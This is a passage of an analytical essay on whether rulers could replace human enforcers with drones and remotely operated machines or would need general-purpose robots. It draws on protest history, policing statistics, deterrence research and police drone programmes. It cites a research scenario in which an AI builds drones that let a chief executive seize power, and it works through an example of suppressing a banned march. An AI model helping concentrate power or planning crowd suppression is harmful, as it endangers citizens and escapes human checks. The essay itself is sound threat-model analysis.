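# Does robotic coercion need general-purpose robots, or only drones and remotely operated machines?

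## The claim that cheap machines could be enough

Coercion means getting people to obey by threatening or inflicting harm or loss. Every state relies on it to some degree, and the people who apply it directly are the state's enforcers, such as police officers, soldiers, riot troopers, guards and border agents. Robotic coercion is the use of machines for some or all of that work. Drones, fixed sensors and remotely operated vehicles are already on sale. A remotely operated machine carries out the decisions of a person who controls it from a distance. General-purpose robots could do most physical tasks a person can, including handling objects and people, but they do not yet exist in useful numbers. Those with a human-like body are called humanoids. A ruler could stop needing enforcers fairly soon if the machines already on sale can replace them, but would have to wait if the job takes general-purpose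 robots.

Madagascar is a recent example of what a ruler loses when enforcers refuse to obey. Protests over power and water shortages began there on 25 September 2025. On Saturday 11 October, police in the capital were using tear gas and stun grenades on several thousand demonstrators when soldiers from an army unit called CAPSAT drove in to join the crowd. Africanews' *Madagascar* (2025) quotes a CAPSAT colonel telling other troops to ignore any order "to shoot at your friends". The police withdrew, and the soldiers escorted the marchers to the city's May 13 Square. The opposition leader said President Andry Rajoelina had left the country by Sunday. The same unit had backed the revolt that brought Rajoelina to power in 2009, as DW's *Madagascar* (2025) reports. CAPSAT runs personnel, logistics and technical services and is not a front-line combat unit.

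The refusal in Bangladesh fourteen months earlier was quieter. On 4 August 2024 the government of Sheikh Hasina declared a shoot-on-sight curfew. That night the army chief met his generals and decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce it, two serving officers told Reuters (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024, *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate*). The next day perhaps a million people marched. Police shot and killed many of them while the army and the border guards largely stood by, according to *4–5 August 2024* (EUAA, 2025), a chronology by the European Union's asylum agency that draws on a UN inquiry. Hasina left by helicopter just before the crowd stormed her residence. Her security forces had used drones to find protesters' exact positions in the last days of fighting, so the government could locate the crowds but ran short of people who would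 shoot at them.

### Why refusal limits rulers

Political scientists call it defection when enforcers refuse orders, stand aside or change sides. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence by small steps, describes two ways the possibility of defection limits what a government can do to its people. A government cannot badly mistreat the part of the population that its security forces come from, because those forces can overthrow it or let somebody else do so. Units or individuals can also refuse particular orders. The paper adds that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security apparatus.

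Statistics on protest support the same conclusion. Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), compared major resistance campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. They attribute this partly to defection, since soldiers find it harder to justify shooting an unarmed crowd and have less to fear from the other side if they give way. Chenoweth later told a Belfer Center interviewer that a crowd's size matters because it can provoke these shifts of loyalty, and gave Serbia in 2000 as an example. If that is right, a crowd facing machines that do not defect would lose much of the advantage of its size.

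The link between nonviolence and defection is well known but not fully settled. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the earlier evidence limited and mixed, and find that the effect depends on the kind of disloyalty. Nonviolent campaigns make shirking, open criticism and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and side-switching are more common when the campaign is violent. Causation is also hard to establish, since soldiers may abandon a government because they already expect it to fall.

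A single refusal may achieve nothing. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead 15,000 personnel and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles of the 38th Group Army into Beijing. According to the transcript of his court martial, in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he still passed the order on to the army's political commissar and said that the unit should carry it out, although he personally would not. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* recounts that soldiers went in without him and killed hundreds of unarmed people, or thousands by some estimates.

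The difference between Xu and the generals in Dhaka is that Xu acted alone. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, explains why this matters in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, he argues that soldiers in a struggle for power mostly want to end up on the winning side and avoid killing one another, so each acts on what he expects the others to do. Troops who dislike a ruler will keep obeying while they think everyone else will, and a faction that seizes the radio station and announces victory can win over the whole army if nobody contradicts it.

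A ruler would therefore not have to replace every enforcer with a machine, only enough of them to change what the rest expect. Davidson says that a loyal tenth of an automated force could carry out a coup if the other nine tenths defaulted to inaction. Bangladesh suggests that this is not always enough against a vast crowd. The army there did default to inaction and the police stayed loyal enough to keep firing, but the government fell anyway because so many people had come out against it.

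### The argument in premises

The claim that cheap machines could free a ruler from enforcers has no standard statement. Laid out in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Rule over an unwilling population rests mainly on deterrence, which prevents an act by making people expect to be caught or harmed for it, and on suppression, which breaks up or stops resistance already under way.
2. Deterrence and suppression need three things: watching people, threatening them, and using force on them from a distance.
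3. Existing machines supply all three.
4. A ruler's dependence on enforcers could therefore end before a robotic industrial explosion, a hypothesised period in which robots build robots and factories, so that physical output grows very fast.

Each step of the argument needs different evidence. A list of what enforcers do, and how much of it is custody (holding a living person against their will), tests premise 1. Buildings, tunnels and arrests test premise 2 because they are the hardest to handle from a distance. The record of police drones, automated checkpoints, fixed guns, armed drones over crowds and robots on the ground is evidence about premise 3. The conclusion about timing depends on how far drones can operate without pilots, what drones and humanoids cost, how many factories produce, and which people a ruler would still need.

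Premise 1 has some support. When Xu objected to the order in 1989, he proposed that if the army had to take part, it should wait in the suburbs "to maintain deterrence". The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), argues that fear of the police and military is often enough to keep people from protesting, and that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power in the same way, with little or no actual violence.

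But a threat only works on people who believe that obeying will keep them safe. Human Rights Watch doubts that autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets from sensor data without a person's approval, could distinguish peaceful demonstrators from violent ones. Its objection is legal, and a ruler who ignores the law might dismiss it. But he would still have a practical reason to care, because people have less reason to stay home if the machines hit those who stay home as well as those who march.

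The weakest step in the argument is from premise 3 to the conclusion. A remotely operated drone replaces a trooper in a square with a pilot in a room, and the pilot can also refuse orders. So can the technicians, and CAPSAT showed that an army's administrators can bring down a president. The conclusion needs a further premise, either that the remaining people are few enough for a ruler to choose and reward them with care, or that the machines have a great deal of autonomy. Autonomy here means the share of sensing, moving and deciding that a machine does without a person. It does not depend on the machine's shape, so a small quadcopter may have much more of it than a humanoid under remote control.

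### Who has argued for it

The economist Noah Smith gave the idea its best-known form in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, a 2014 essay for Quartz. In 1400, as he tells it, a mounted archer who had trained all his life could be killed by a farmer with a gun and two weeks' practice. Cheap firearms made numbers decisive, so anyone who wanted power, even Stalin or Mao, had to win over a great many people. Once autonomous drones cost less than infantry at any scale, he argues, large numbers of supporters will no longer be necessary, and a tyranny will be able to survive any shift in popular opinion. Smith pictures quadrotors flushing gunmen out of buildings and smart munitions falling from high-altitude blimps. The essay includes no humanoid soldiers, but its argument depends on autonomy, and Smith notes that the drones of the day were only remote-control weapons.

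Smith's history probably overstates the importance of guns. If widespread gun ownership were what kept rulers in check, armed campaigns should have succeeded more often than unarmed ones, but Stephan and Chenoweth found that unarmed campaigns succeeded about twice as often. Popular power in the twentieth century seems to have depended more on soldiers refusing to shoot than on citizens being armed. This changes Smith's mechanism but not his conclusion, because an unarmed crowd can't win over a drone that has no pilot.

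In a 2025 post on his blog Noahpinion, *The future of war is the future of society*, Smith declares the essay's prediction "utterly vindicated" by the war in Ukraine and quotes the military analyst Michael Kofman, who attributes most daily casualties there to drones. This is strong evidence for the part of premise 3 that concerns force at a distance, but weaker evidence that dependence on people has ended. Smith writes that humans still pilot the drones, that jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, and that a shortage of skilled operators limits how many drones an army can use at once. In Kofman's account, many Ukrainian brigades now take more of their losses among drone crews and logistics troops than among infantry, so the army still needs people, though further back from the front. Smith expects autonomy to change this soon. However, he is writing about wars between states, and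 an army's ability to kill anything in a strip 20 to 25 kilometres deep does not show that it can govern a city.

Human Rights Watch (2012) warned early on that autocrats could turn fully autonomous weapons on their own people. Two years later, in *Shaking the Foundations*, it complained that the debate had largely ignored the use of these weapons beyond the battlefield.

The fullest recent treatment is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They write that "even dictators rely on others" and that AI could remove this constraint. The report lends support to both sides. It focuses on the risk from AI that surpasses top human experts and controls robots able to replace soldiers and manual labourers completely. Yet one of its scenarios ends with thousands of small drones patrolling a capital and quashing any opposition, which sounds like the claim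 that cheap machines could be enough.

Before the small drones appear in the scenario, though, a company's AI has automated physical work and built up a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots, which make the drones on the chief executive's orders. How much this supports the view that general-purpose robots are the threshold depends on why the scenario includes them, and the reason appears to be secrecy. A private usurper who hired human workers to assemble an army would risk exposure. A head of state has budgets, suppliers and a lawful excuse for buying police equipment, and can use factories full of ordinary employees. The scenario leaves open whether the drones would be enough for such a ruler. In the AXRP interview, Davidson calls the robot that fully replaces a soldier "the most extreme case".

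Kulveit and colleagues expect wider surveillance and increasingly capable autonomous military units to weaken the security forces' power to overthrow a government or refuse its orders. They add that a state might predict unrest and shut it down before it builds up. None of this requires a machine with hands. However, they set no threshold, and they don't go through the security forces' work task by task, as the opposing view starts by doing.

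### General-purpose robots as the threshold

On the opposing view, holding a population takes people, or machines that can do everything people do. Driving a crowd from a square takes an evening, but afterwards somebody has to enter homes, take suspects away and guard them, and some of these tasks need hands. If a regime cannot last without these tasks, the people who do them can still bring it down by refusing, however many drones it has. Automating nine tasks out of ten would then mean that the regime needed fewer enforcers but still needed some, and those who remained might even have more bargaining power.

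Bangladesh lends this view some weight. Hasina's forces had rifles, helicopters and drones, and were plainly ready to kill. The UN inquiry estimates almost 400 deaths on 5 August alone, many of them in the attempt to stop the march, which arrived anyway. By the police's count, crowds destroyed or damaged 450 of the country's 639 police stations. Force from a distance did not hold the ground, at least in the amounts available that day. A defender of cheap machines can reply that there was too little force, and that one that never tired or lost its nerve would have continued until the streets were empty, and no event on record settles whether that is true.

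The two sides also differ over whether coercion is more like a chain or a sum. In a chain every task is necessary, so one that machines cannot do is enough to preserve dependence. In a sum, more of one thing makes up for less of another. A ruler who cannot arrest people by machine might watch them more closely, confine them to their districts, or kill where he would once have imprisoned. The cruder the rule he will settle for, the fewer hands he needs, which means that the threshold depends partly on the ruler's aims. (Some would add that no quantity of force makes up for a want of legitimacy.)

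The choice of threshold also affects whether a ruler would still need workers when he no longer needed human enforcers. General-purpose robots could replace miners and dockers as readily as riot police. If coercion requires them, a ruler would probably stop needing workers at about the same time as soldiers, with an industrial explosion under way or close. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that physical output in a fully automated economy would double roughly every year, where it now takes decades. If cheap machines are enough, soldiers could lose their veto while human labour still runs the economy. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes even the opening phase of the explosion as human labour under AI direction. Those workers could still strike, even if the government's guards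 were machines that could not.

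## What human enforcers do and which tasks need hands

O*NET OnLine's *Police and Sheriff's Patrol Officers*, an entry in an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, lists 30 tasks. Most of them consist of looking, talking, driving or writing, such as monitoring traffic, questioning people who enter secured areas, interviewing witnesses, testifying in court and writing reports. On a plain reading, nine involve taking hold of a person or an object. Four of these include making arrests, and the other five are escorting prisoners, booking them, placing people in protective custody, giving first aid and confiscating property.

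A count like this gives a daily task the same weight as a yearly one, so it probably understates how physical the job is. In the database's survey of patrol officers, 48 percent said they worked "very close (near touching)" to other people, and 38 percent said they dealt with physically aggressive people every day.

Prison work is rougher than patrol. *Correctional Officers and Jailers*, from O*NET OnLine, lists 27 tasks, including searching prisoners and their cells, using handcuffs and physical force, taking fingerprints, recapturing escapees, and handing out meals and medicine. Of the correctional officers surveyed, 63 percent faced violent or aggressive people daily. About 43 percent used their hands almost continually, compared with 28 percent of patrol officers, but the question covers using any object, tool or control, including a steering wheel.

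Neither list has much on crowds. The US Army's field manual *Civil Disturbance Operations* (2005) gives commanders four basic options for dealing with a crowd: monitor it, block it, contain it or disperse it. Monitoring needs no hands. Blocking and containing need a physical barrier, which can be a fence or a parked lorry instead of a row of soldiers with shields. Dispersal relies on people walking away, and the manual has small teams go in and pull out individuals who won't.

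The table sorts all this work by what somebody physically has to do.

| Task | What it includes | Does it need hands? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Patrol, traffic monitoring, head counts, following a crowd | No |
| Being present | Standing at a corner, a gate or a courthouse | No, if people believe that force is close behind |
| Warning | Orders to stop or leave, tickets, threats | No |
| Force at a distance | Guns, tear gas, projectiles | Not at the moment of use; loading and repair do |
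| Blocking movement | Cordons, roadblocks, locked gates | Partly: a gate can hold a line, but somebody must set up barriers and deal with people who climb them |
| Searching | Pockets, bags, cars, cells, homes | Mostly: scanners can find an object but not remove it |
| Restraining | Handcuffs, holds, pinning to the ground | Yes |
| Moving people | Escorting, carrying, driving prisoners | Only if they refuse to walk |
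| Guarding | Watching cells, checking locks, feeding prisoners, stopping fights | Partly |
| Service work | First aid, road accidents, disputes, lost property | Often |

### How often each task comes up

Statistics cover watching and being present poorly because these tasks leave few records unless something happens. Calls to the police are easier to count. *Policing and public health calls for service in Philadelphia* sorts 1.07 million incidents by type. Crime accounted for 40 percent of the incidents and 55 percent of officers' time. Most of the other incidents were quality-of-life complaints, traffic, community matters and medical problems. The Vera Institute's *Most 911 Calls Have Nothing To Do With Crime* covers nine US cities between January 2019 and November 2021. In most of them, fewer than 3 percent of calls concerned violent crime.

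The categories used to sort police calls are loose. Vera Institute's *911 analysis civilian crisis responders* criticizes a well-known study for putting only 1.3 percent of calls under mental distress while filing another 16.2 percent under "disorder", which may include some of the same people. Service work can also take more staff time than its share of calls suggests. In the data behind *Operationalizing deployment time in police calls for service*, health incidents were 5.5 percent of the total but took almost 12 percent of police time, counting every unit sent.

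A ruler who cared only about staying in power could drop most of this service work, and with it much of the need for hands. But the public does much of a police force's watching without pay, and people might stop reporting to a force that offered them only threats. *Contacts Between Police and the Public, 2022* (Tapp and Davis, 2024) estimates that 29.7 million US residents aged 16 or over contacted the police that year, while police stopped or approached 20.3 million. Almost half of those who initiated their most recent contact did so to report a possible crime.

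Force is rare in these encounters. Of the 49 million people who had any contact with police in 2022, 1.5 percent experienced force or the threat of it. Tapp and Davis also asked about people's latest contact if police had started it or it followed a traffic accident. Officers handcuffed 1.8 percent of these people; pushed, grabbed, hit or kicked 0.6 percent; and used a weapon or some other kind of force on 0.2 percent. About one person in 500 tried to get away or physically resisted. Traffic stops led to a search or an arrest for 4 percent of drivers, and 78 percent of street stops ended with no warning, ticket, search or arrest. The survey leaves out people in jails and prisons, who are likely to have had worse encounters.

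When police use force, they mostly use their hands. Officers in England and Wales filed 812,449 use-of-force reports in the year to March 2025, recording 1.15 million tactics, according to the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025). Restraint made up 63 percent of these tactics, and unarmed skills, such as escorting, strikes and joint locks, made up another 24 percent. Less-lethal weapons, which are meant to hurt or disable without killing, made up 3 percent and firearms 0.6 percent. Seven in ten of the reported incidents ended in an arrest.

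Newer local figures are similar. South Yorkshire Police's *Use of force* has 5,489 records for the last three months of 2025. Of these, 4,456 involved unarmed skills or ground restraint and 228 involved a Taser. Officers also recorded talking to the person in 4,922. PSNI's *Use of Force by the Police in Northern Ireland* (2026) lists 22,827 uses of force in the year to March 2026, of which 58 percent were unarmed physical tactics.

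*Police workforce England and Wales* records the equivalent of 145,550 full-time officers in September 2025, so there were only between five and six force reports per officer a year. A machine that could do everything except lay hands on people could therefore cover most of an officer's working week, but it could not make most of the arrests.

The British figures are limited evidence because they leave out force used in designated public order events, where a threatened ruler would need it most. They also reflect police working under laws that limit force, and a government without such laws might shoot people whom a British constable would wrestle to the ground.

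### Taking something and making people give it

Officers in England and Wales recorded aiming firearms 6,884 times that year and firing them four times. Two thirds of the handcuffing was "compliant", meaning the person followed instructions and did not resist. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) gives the standard account of why force works this way. It distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Taking relies on brute force, which can drive an army off a hill, empty a safe or kill a rival, but succeeds only when somebody uses it. Making someone give relies on the power to hurt, which works best when held in reserve, because people give way to avoid harm that is still to come.

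Schelling notes that brute force can accomplish only what needs no cooperation from the victim. In his example of an arrest, a man who knocks another out with one blow then has to carry him to jail, but if he uses a hold that hurts only while the prisoner resists, he can make the prisoner walk there.

Much of the table depends on whether people cooperate. Warning, blocking and force at a distance can move thousands of people if they move themselves. Hands become necessary when someone can't or won't cooperate, which only a small minority of people do in ordinary policing. A machine that can only hurt people might therefore control most of them most of the time.

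But threatening harm requires more of an enforcer than using brute force does, because the target has to know what the enforcer wants, be able to do it, and trust that obeying will keep him safe. In October 2022 Indonesian police fired tear gas into the stands of Kanjuruhan stadium in Malang. The gas worked as a threat in that the crowd tried to leave, but people couldn't comply because the exits were narrow or shut, and 135 died. A threat from a drone over a square can fail in the same way if the side streets are closed, if its order is in the wrong language, or if its operator can't tell a person surrendering from one reaching for something.

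Some demands are also harder to enforce by threat than others, so machines that watch and hurt people are far better suited to enforcing curfews than round-ups. Schelling distinguishes between deterring people from doing something and compelling them to do something, which he calls compellence. A curfew relies on deterrence. Most people can obey it by doing nothing, and anyone who breaks it is visible from the air. Ordering a family to come out and hand over their son is compellence, which requires a deadline, a way to tell whether the family is stalling, and a punishment that does not kill the person the government wants alive.

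### Whether watching deters when nobody comes

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence on ordinary crime in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. The good evidence concerns the chance of being caught, rather than the chance of being convicted or punished afterwards. If this applies to political offences, better sensors would add more to a drone's deterrent effect than heavier weapons would.

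Catching an offender has two parts, however. If the state identifies him with probability i and then acts against him with probability f, his chance of punishment is i × f. Cameras can push i close to 1, but nobody is punished if f is zero. Suppose cameras identify 90 percent of the people on a march, and the police have enough staff to arrest 1 percent of those identified. A marcher's risk of arrest is then 0.9 percent, which most people willing to march would probably accept.

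Nagin, Robert Solow and Cynthia Lum, in *Deterrence, Criminal Opportunities, and Police* (2015), model this from the offender's side. A would-be offender who comes across an opportunity takes it if the risk of being caught looks low enough. Police change that risk in two roles. An officer parked outside a liquor store acts as a sentinel, making a robbery unattractive before it starts, and an officer who chases the robber afterwards acts as an apprehender. A hovering drone seems well suited to sentinel work even without hands, but the parked officer deters partly because he can get out of the car.

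Sentinels reduce crime modestly. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga et al., 2019) reviewed 65 studies of concentrating police on the few streets where most crime happens. Of 78 tests, 62 showed a notable fall in crime, and crime tended to fall on nearby streets too. *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?* (Braga and Weisburd, 2022) put the average reduction at 16 percent. Programmes that also changed the places themselves or worked on the local causes of crime did better than extra patrol alone.

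*CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh, Farrington and colleagues, 2019) pooled 40 years of studies and found that cameras reduced crime by 13 percent. That is close to the figure for patrols, but the largest effects were in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Schemes in which staff actively watched the screens did better than those that only recorded, and cameras worked best when combined with several other measures.

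*The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol* (Piza, Caplan, Kennedy and Gilchrist, 2015) reports a randomised trial in Newark, New Jersey, which already had cameras. Some areas got an extra camera operator and patrol cars that responded only to what the operator saw. Violent crime and disorder fell there by roughly 40 to 50 percent compared with areas that had cameras and ordinary dispatch. The trial changed the monitoring and the response together, so it can't separate their effects, but the result is what one would expect if f had been the bottleneck.

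An older case comes closer to having no police response at all. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the Danish police, and improvised, unarmed guards took their place for the rest of the war. The Norwegian jurist Johannes Andenaes reports in *Punishment and Deterrence* (1974) that robberies in Copenhagen rose about tenfold, while fraud and embezzlement, where the victim usually knows who did it, rose much less. Conditions in an occupied country in the last winter of a war make this weak evidence, but the difference between the two kinds of crime is hard to explain by the war alone.

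Speed cameras are the best evidence on the other side. Drivers slow down even though no officer comes, because the number plate identifies the owner and the fine arrives by post. Surveillance can evidently deter people without an officer present when the state has another way to penalize them. A government that controls bank accounts, jobs, travel permits and electricity has many such ways, and software can operate most of them. Bailiffs are still needed to collect from people who don't pay their fines, but they visit few people.

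Canada tried both kinds of sanction in February 2022, when lorry drivers blockaded central Ottawa. Under emergency powers, banks froze about 280 accounts, which may well have persuaded some drivers to leave early. But police still needed a three-day operation on foot to clear the streets, and the government used the same powers to compel towing firms that had been refusing to move the lorries.

Rebels are also harder to deter than thieves, partly because marchers, unlike burglars, want to be seen. In January 2014, people near the clashes in central Kyiv received a text message telling them they were registered as participants in a mass disturbance. The protests continued, and President Yanukovych fled a month later.

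### A banned march of 10,000 people

In this example, a government has banned a march planned for Saturday in its capital, and 10,000 people intend to go anyway. The numbers below are assumptions, chosen to be easy to follow.

On Friday the work is watching and warning, which doesn't need hands. Software reads public posts, identifies twenty organisers and sends a threat by phone to everyone who has shown interest. If the government wants the organisers in a cell before morning, somebody has to go to twenty addresses, get through the doors and bring them out. It could instead cut off their phones and tell them to stay at home, and then it would need to send somebody only if one of them went out.

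On Saturday morning the task is to keep people from gathering. Operators can shut metro stations and raise bollards remotely, and drones with loudspeakers can order arrivals to turn back. Temporary barriers need a crew to put them up and another to restore them when the crowd pulls them down. Searching 10,000 residents for 30 seconds each before letting them through would take 83 hours of work, or a little over four hours for 20 searchers. Walk-through scanners would cut that time considerably, but someone would still have to take away whatever they found.

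By noon the crowd is moving, and the government has to decide whether to stop it. Following the march and recording faces doesn't require hands. Ordering the crowd to disperse and then using tear gas doesn't either, provided that the streets behind the crowd are open. If 9,800 people leave at this point, the march is nearly over and almost none of the work has required hands.

The other 200 sit down and link arms. Gas will move some of them, but those with masks and wet cloths may stay. If moving one person takes four officers 20 minutes, clearing all 200 takes about 270 officer-hours, which would occupy a squad of 100 for nearly three hours. Real police operations can be this large. In August 2025 the Metropolitan Police arrested more than 500 people at one demonstration in London, most of them for quietly holding placards in support of a banned group. Nearly half of those arrested were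 60 or older. A ruler with no human officers and no general-purpose robots could leave the 200 where they are, wait for thirst and cold to drive them away, or shoot them. After a shooting, someone would still have to carry away the dead and wounded, and the killings in Dhaka show that shooting protesters can fail to deter the next crowd.

The work in the week after the march is mostly paperwork. Cameras have identified several thousand marchers, and software can fine them, dismiss them from state jobs or bar them from trains. But to imprison even 100 of them, the government needs people to fetch, search and guard them. Staffing a single guard post around the clock takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for illness or leave. If there is another march the following Saturday, the same drones can fly over it, but the guards will still be busy with the first week's prisoners.

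## Police drones that arrive first and stay overhead

A drone as first responder (DFR) programme keeps drones at fixed sites around a city and flies one to an emergency call, usually ahead of officers. Police in Chula Vista, California, started the first programme in 2018 and have since flown more than 25,000 missions. The drones carry cameras and sometimes loudspeakers, but no weapons. Their record is therefore a fair test of how much police work a machine can do by watching and warning people, without touching them.

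### A flight from call to return

In Chula Vista, a police officer called the teleoperator listens to 911 calls live in a control room, with a map that shows where each caller is. The officer can launch a drone before a dispatcher has sent a patrol car (Chula Vista Police Department, 2026). The drone takes off from the roof of police headquarters and climbs to between 200 and 300 feet, according to UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*. Newer programmes use docks, boxes that shelter, charge and release the drone with nobody on the roof.

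American air rules require pilots to see and avoid other aircraft, but the drone soon flies out of sight of its pilot, who works at a desk. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will waive the rule under conditions listed in its *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025). About 87 percent of applicants choose a version that keeps the drone within 200 feet of the ground or close above buildings and trees, where other aircraft seldom fly. The rest have radar or other detection equipment and may fly up to 400 feet.

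Once the drone arrives, its video goes to the teleoperator and to the phones of responding officers and their supervisors (Cal Cities, 2021). In 2019 callers in Chula Vista reported a man waving a gun. A drone was overhead in about 90 seconds, and the teleoperator saw the man light a cigarette with the "gun" and told the officers on their way that it was a lighter. If nothing at the scene needs an officer, the pilot can close the call without one. In Montgomery County, Maryland, the pilot can also phone the caller for more details before deciding.

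The drone then flies home to recharge. If the incident is still going on, another drone has to replace it, and Chula Vista's police needed further permission to do this. In November 2020 the FAA let them fly two drones close together at one incident, and in 2021 it let them launch two from each site.

Software increasingly flies the route, so the pilot's main work is to choose the calls, point the camera, interpret the video and advise the officers. *Drone as First Responder Programs* (King, Major and McCollum, 2023) describes the person who dispatches the drone as a trained police officer. Some programmes also need a second person, such as the observer Montgomery County has kept on the roof to watch the drone throughout its flight. The FAA's standard waiver no longer requires an observer, but it is still written for one pilot per drone.

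### From one city to a thousand waivers

Chula Vista got permission to expand its drone programme in stages. In May 2019 the FAA allowed its drones to fly beyond the pilot's sight, up to three miles from the launch site. A second launch site that August put about a third of the city within reach, including the areas that produced nearly 70 percent of priority calls. Two more sites extended the programme to the whole city by November 2021.

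Other departments were slow to follow, partly because of the paperwork. A waiver often took 11 months or more, according to the trade site Police1, and each flight needed both a pilot and an observer, usually on a rooftop. Government Technology's *FAA Flexible Drone Waivers Offer Boost for First Responders* reports that police in Fort Wayne, Indiana, received the first waiver of the observer requirement at the end of 2024. In April 2025 the FAA replaced its custom applications with checklists that departments email in. DroneXL (2026) found that several of the first applicants were approved within three days.

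By February 2026 more than 1,000 public safety agencies had waivers under the new process. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published the list and an FAA representative's figure of 976 waivers for the seven years before that process. Police1 counts just over 50 DFR waivers from 2018 to 2024. These two earlier counts end only a few months apart, so they probably cover different kinds of permission, but the rise is steep by either count.

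The rise in actual flying is harder to measure. A waiver only permits flights, and many of the agencies on the list have not started a programme. The list also includes some fire departments. Axon, which makes the Taser and police body cameras, estimates that a DFR mission starts somewhere in the United States every 30 seconds, which would be about a million a year. The FAA has proposed a general rule that would make flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that the proposal drew more than 3,000 comments in its first round.

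Companies are investing heavily in this growth. In November 2026 Axon announced a $1.2 billion investment in Skydio, an American drone maker, after the two had considered a full takeover. Page (2026), in *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition*, reports that the deal values Skydio at $5.2 billion before the investment, adds about 20 percent to Axon's holding and gives Axon no votes. Axon also becomes the only distributor of Skydio drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. The rival drone maker BRINC raised $125 million in July 2026 in a round led by the police-radio company Motorola Solutions. BRINC wants to put drones at all 80,000 American police and fire stations, according to its announcement, *BRINC Raises $125M to Put a 911 Response Drone* (sUAS News, 2026).

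### How often a drone saves an officer the trip

Sellers and police departments supply most of the published results. Axon says that agencies using Skydio's system have cut response times to priority calls by as much as 65 percent, a figure that presumably describes the best department (Roebuck (2026), *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*). In its marketing, Axon also credits the programme in Brookhaven, a small city on the edge of Atlanta, with clearing 10 percent of 911 calls. Tucson's police and fire departments, which launched a programme in December 2026, forecast that drones will arrive in two to three minutes (FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026)).

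Chula Vista's police publish far more data. By 8 May 2026 their drones had arrived first 17,170 times, taking 97 seconds on average. This average leaves out calls where a patrol car arrived first. In an earlier release, the City of Chula Vista reported averages of 93 seconds when the drone arrived first and 110 seconds overall. The police also count 4,629 calls to which no patrol officer had to respond, equal to almost 19 percent of missions.

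That share seems to have fallen. Up to the earlier release, drones had arrived first 14,830 times and made a patrol response unnecessary 4,336 times, or 29 for every 100 first arrivals. Between the two releases, they arrived first another 2,340 times but made only 293 responses unnecessary, about 13 per 100. Drones also played a part in 1,303 more arrests in that period, raising the total from 2,835 to 4,138. The department may have changed how it counts, or it may now send drones to more serious calls, in which case they have become more useful to officers without replacing them more often.

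Independent evidence has only begun to appear. Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist who spent 20 years as a police officer, worked with the Montgomery County police from December 2025 to April 2026 on what University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* describes as the world's first randomised trial of DFR. It covered 652 drone deployments:

- The median drone reached the scene 4.6 minutes after the call, against 12.3 minutes for patrol.
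- When both went, the drone arrived first nearly 74 percent of the time.
- Pilots decided in 19.5 percent of deployments that nobody needed to attend in person.

Response times also improved on calls that got no drone, which suggests that the flights freed officers for other work.

The county's own dashboard showed drones arriving in just over one minute on average in 2024, according to WTOP's *Drones by the numbers* (2024). Mourtgos measured from the phone call, while the dashboard times may have been measured from take-off, which would explain much of the difference. His 19.5 percent is close to Chula Vista's figure, so the police there were probably not exaggerating much. But both numbers depend on the judgement of whoever was watching the screen. Patrol officers might also have closed some of the same calls within a minute of arriving, or never have gone to them.

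San Francisco's police planned a more direct test for the summer of 2026. Coles (2026), in *Trial Phoenix*, registered a design in which the pilot flips a coin for each suitable low-priority call to decide whether a drone handles it. The police expected about 2,500 such calls a month and meant to compare waiting times, the time taken to clear a call, and how calls ended. The design is simple and could answer the question well. However, the department would be evaluating itself, and pilots could ignore the results of their own coin flips.

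The kind of call matters as much as the number. Disturbances and psychological evaluations made up more than half of the programme's first 2,500 or so calls, according to the Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020). A later breakdown in Western City puts disturbances at 27 percent, domestic violence at 14 percent and traffic collisions at 12 percent. A Government Technology analysis cited by EFF found that many flights concerned loud music, homeless people and mental health. A pilot can close a noise complaint by seeing that the party has ended, but he can't close a domestic assault that way. A ruler could also drop service work such as noise complaints, so the officers' time that drones save in an American suburb is weak evidence of how many enforcers he could do without.

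The speed would be more useful to him, because a drone that keeps a suspect in view until officers arrive makes both identification and arrest more likely. But pilots ruled out sending an officer in only about a fifth of the Montgomery deployments.

### How many aircraft it takes to stay

A drone that answers calls only has to get there. To keep watch permanently, a police force needs enough drones to relieve one another. Let t be the minutes a drone spends flying out and back, s the minutes it spends on station, and r the minutes it needs to recharge. Each drone repeats a cycle of t + s + r minutes and watches for s of them. The number of aircraft needed for one continuous watch is therefore

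N = (t + s + r) / s

rounded up to a whole number. The battery limits t and s together. If it lasts F minutes in the air, then s = F − t, and the formula becomes N = (F + r) / (F − t). A longer trip raises N quickly because it takes time away from the watch.

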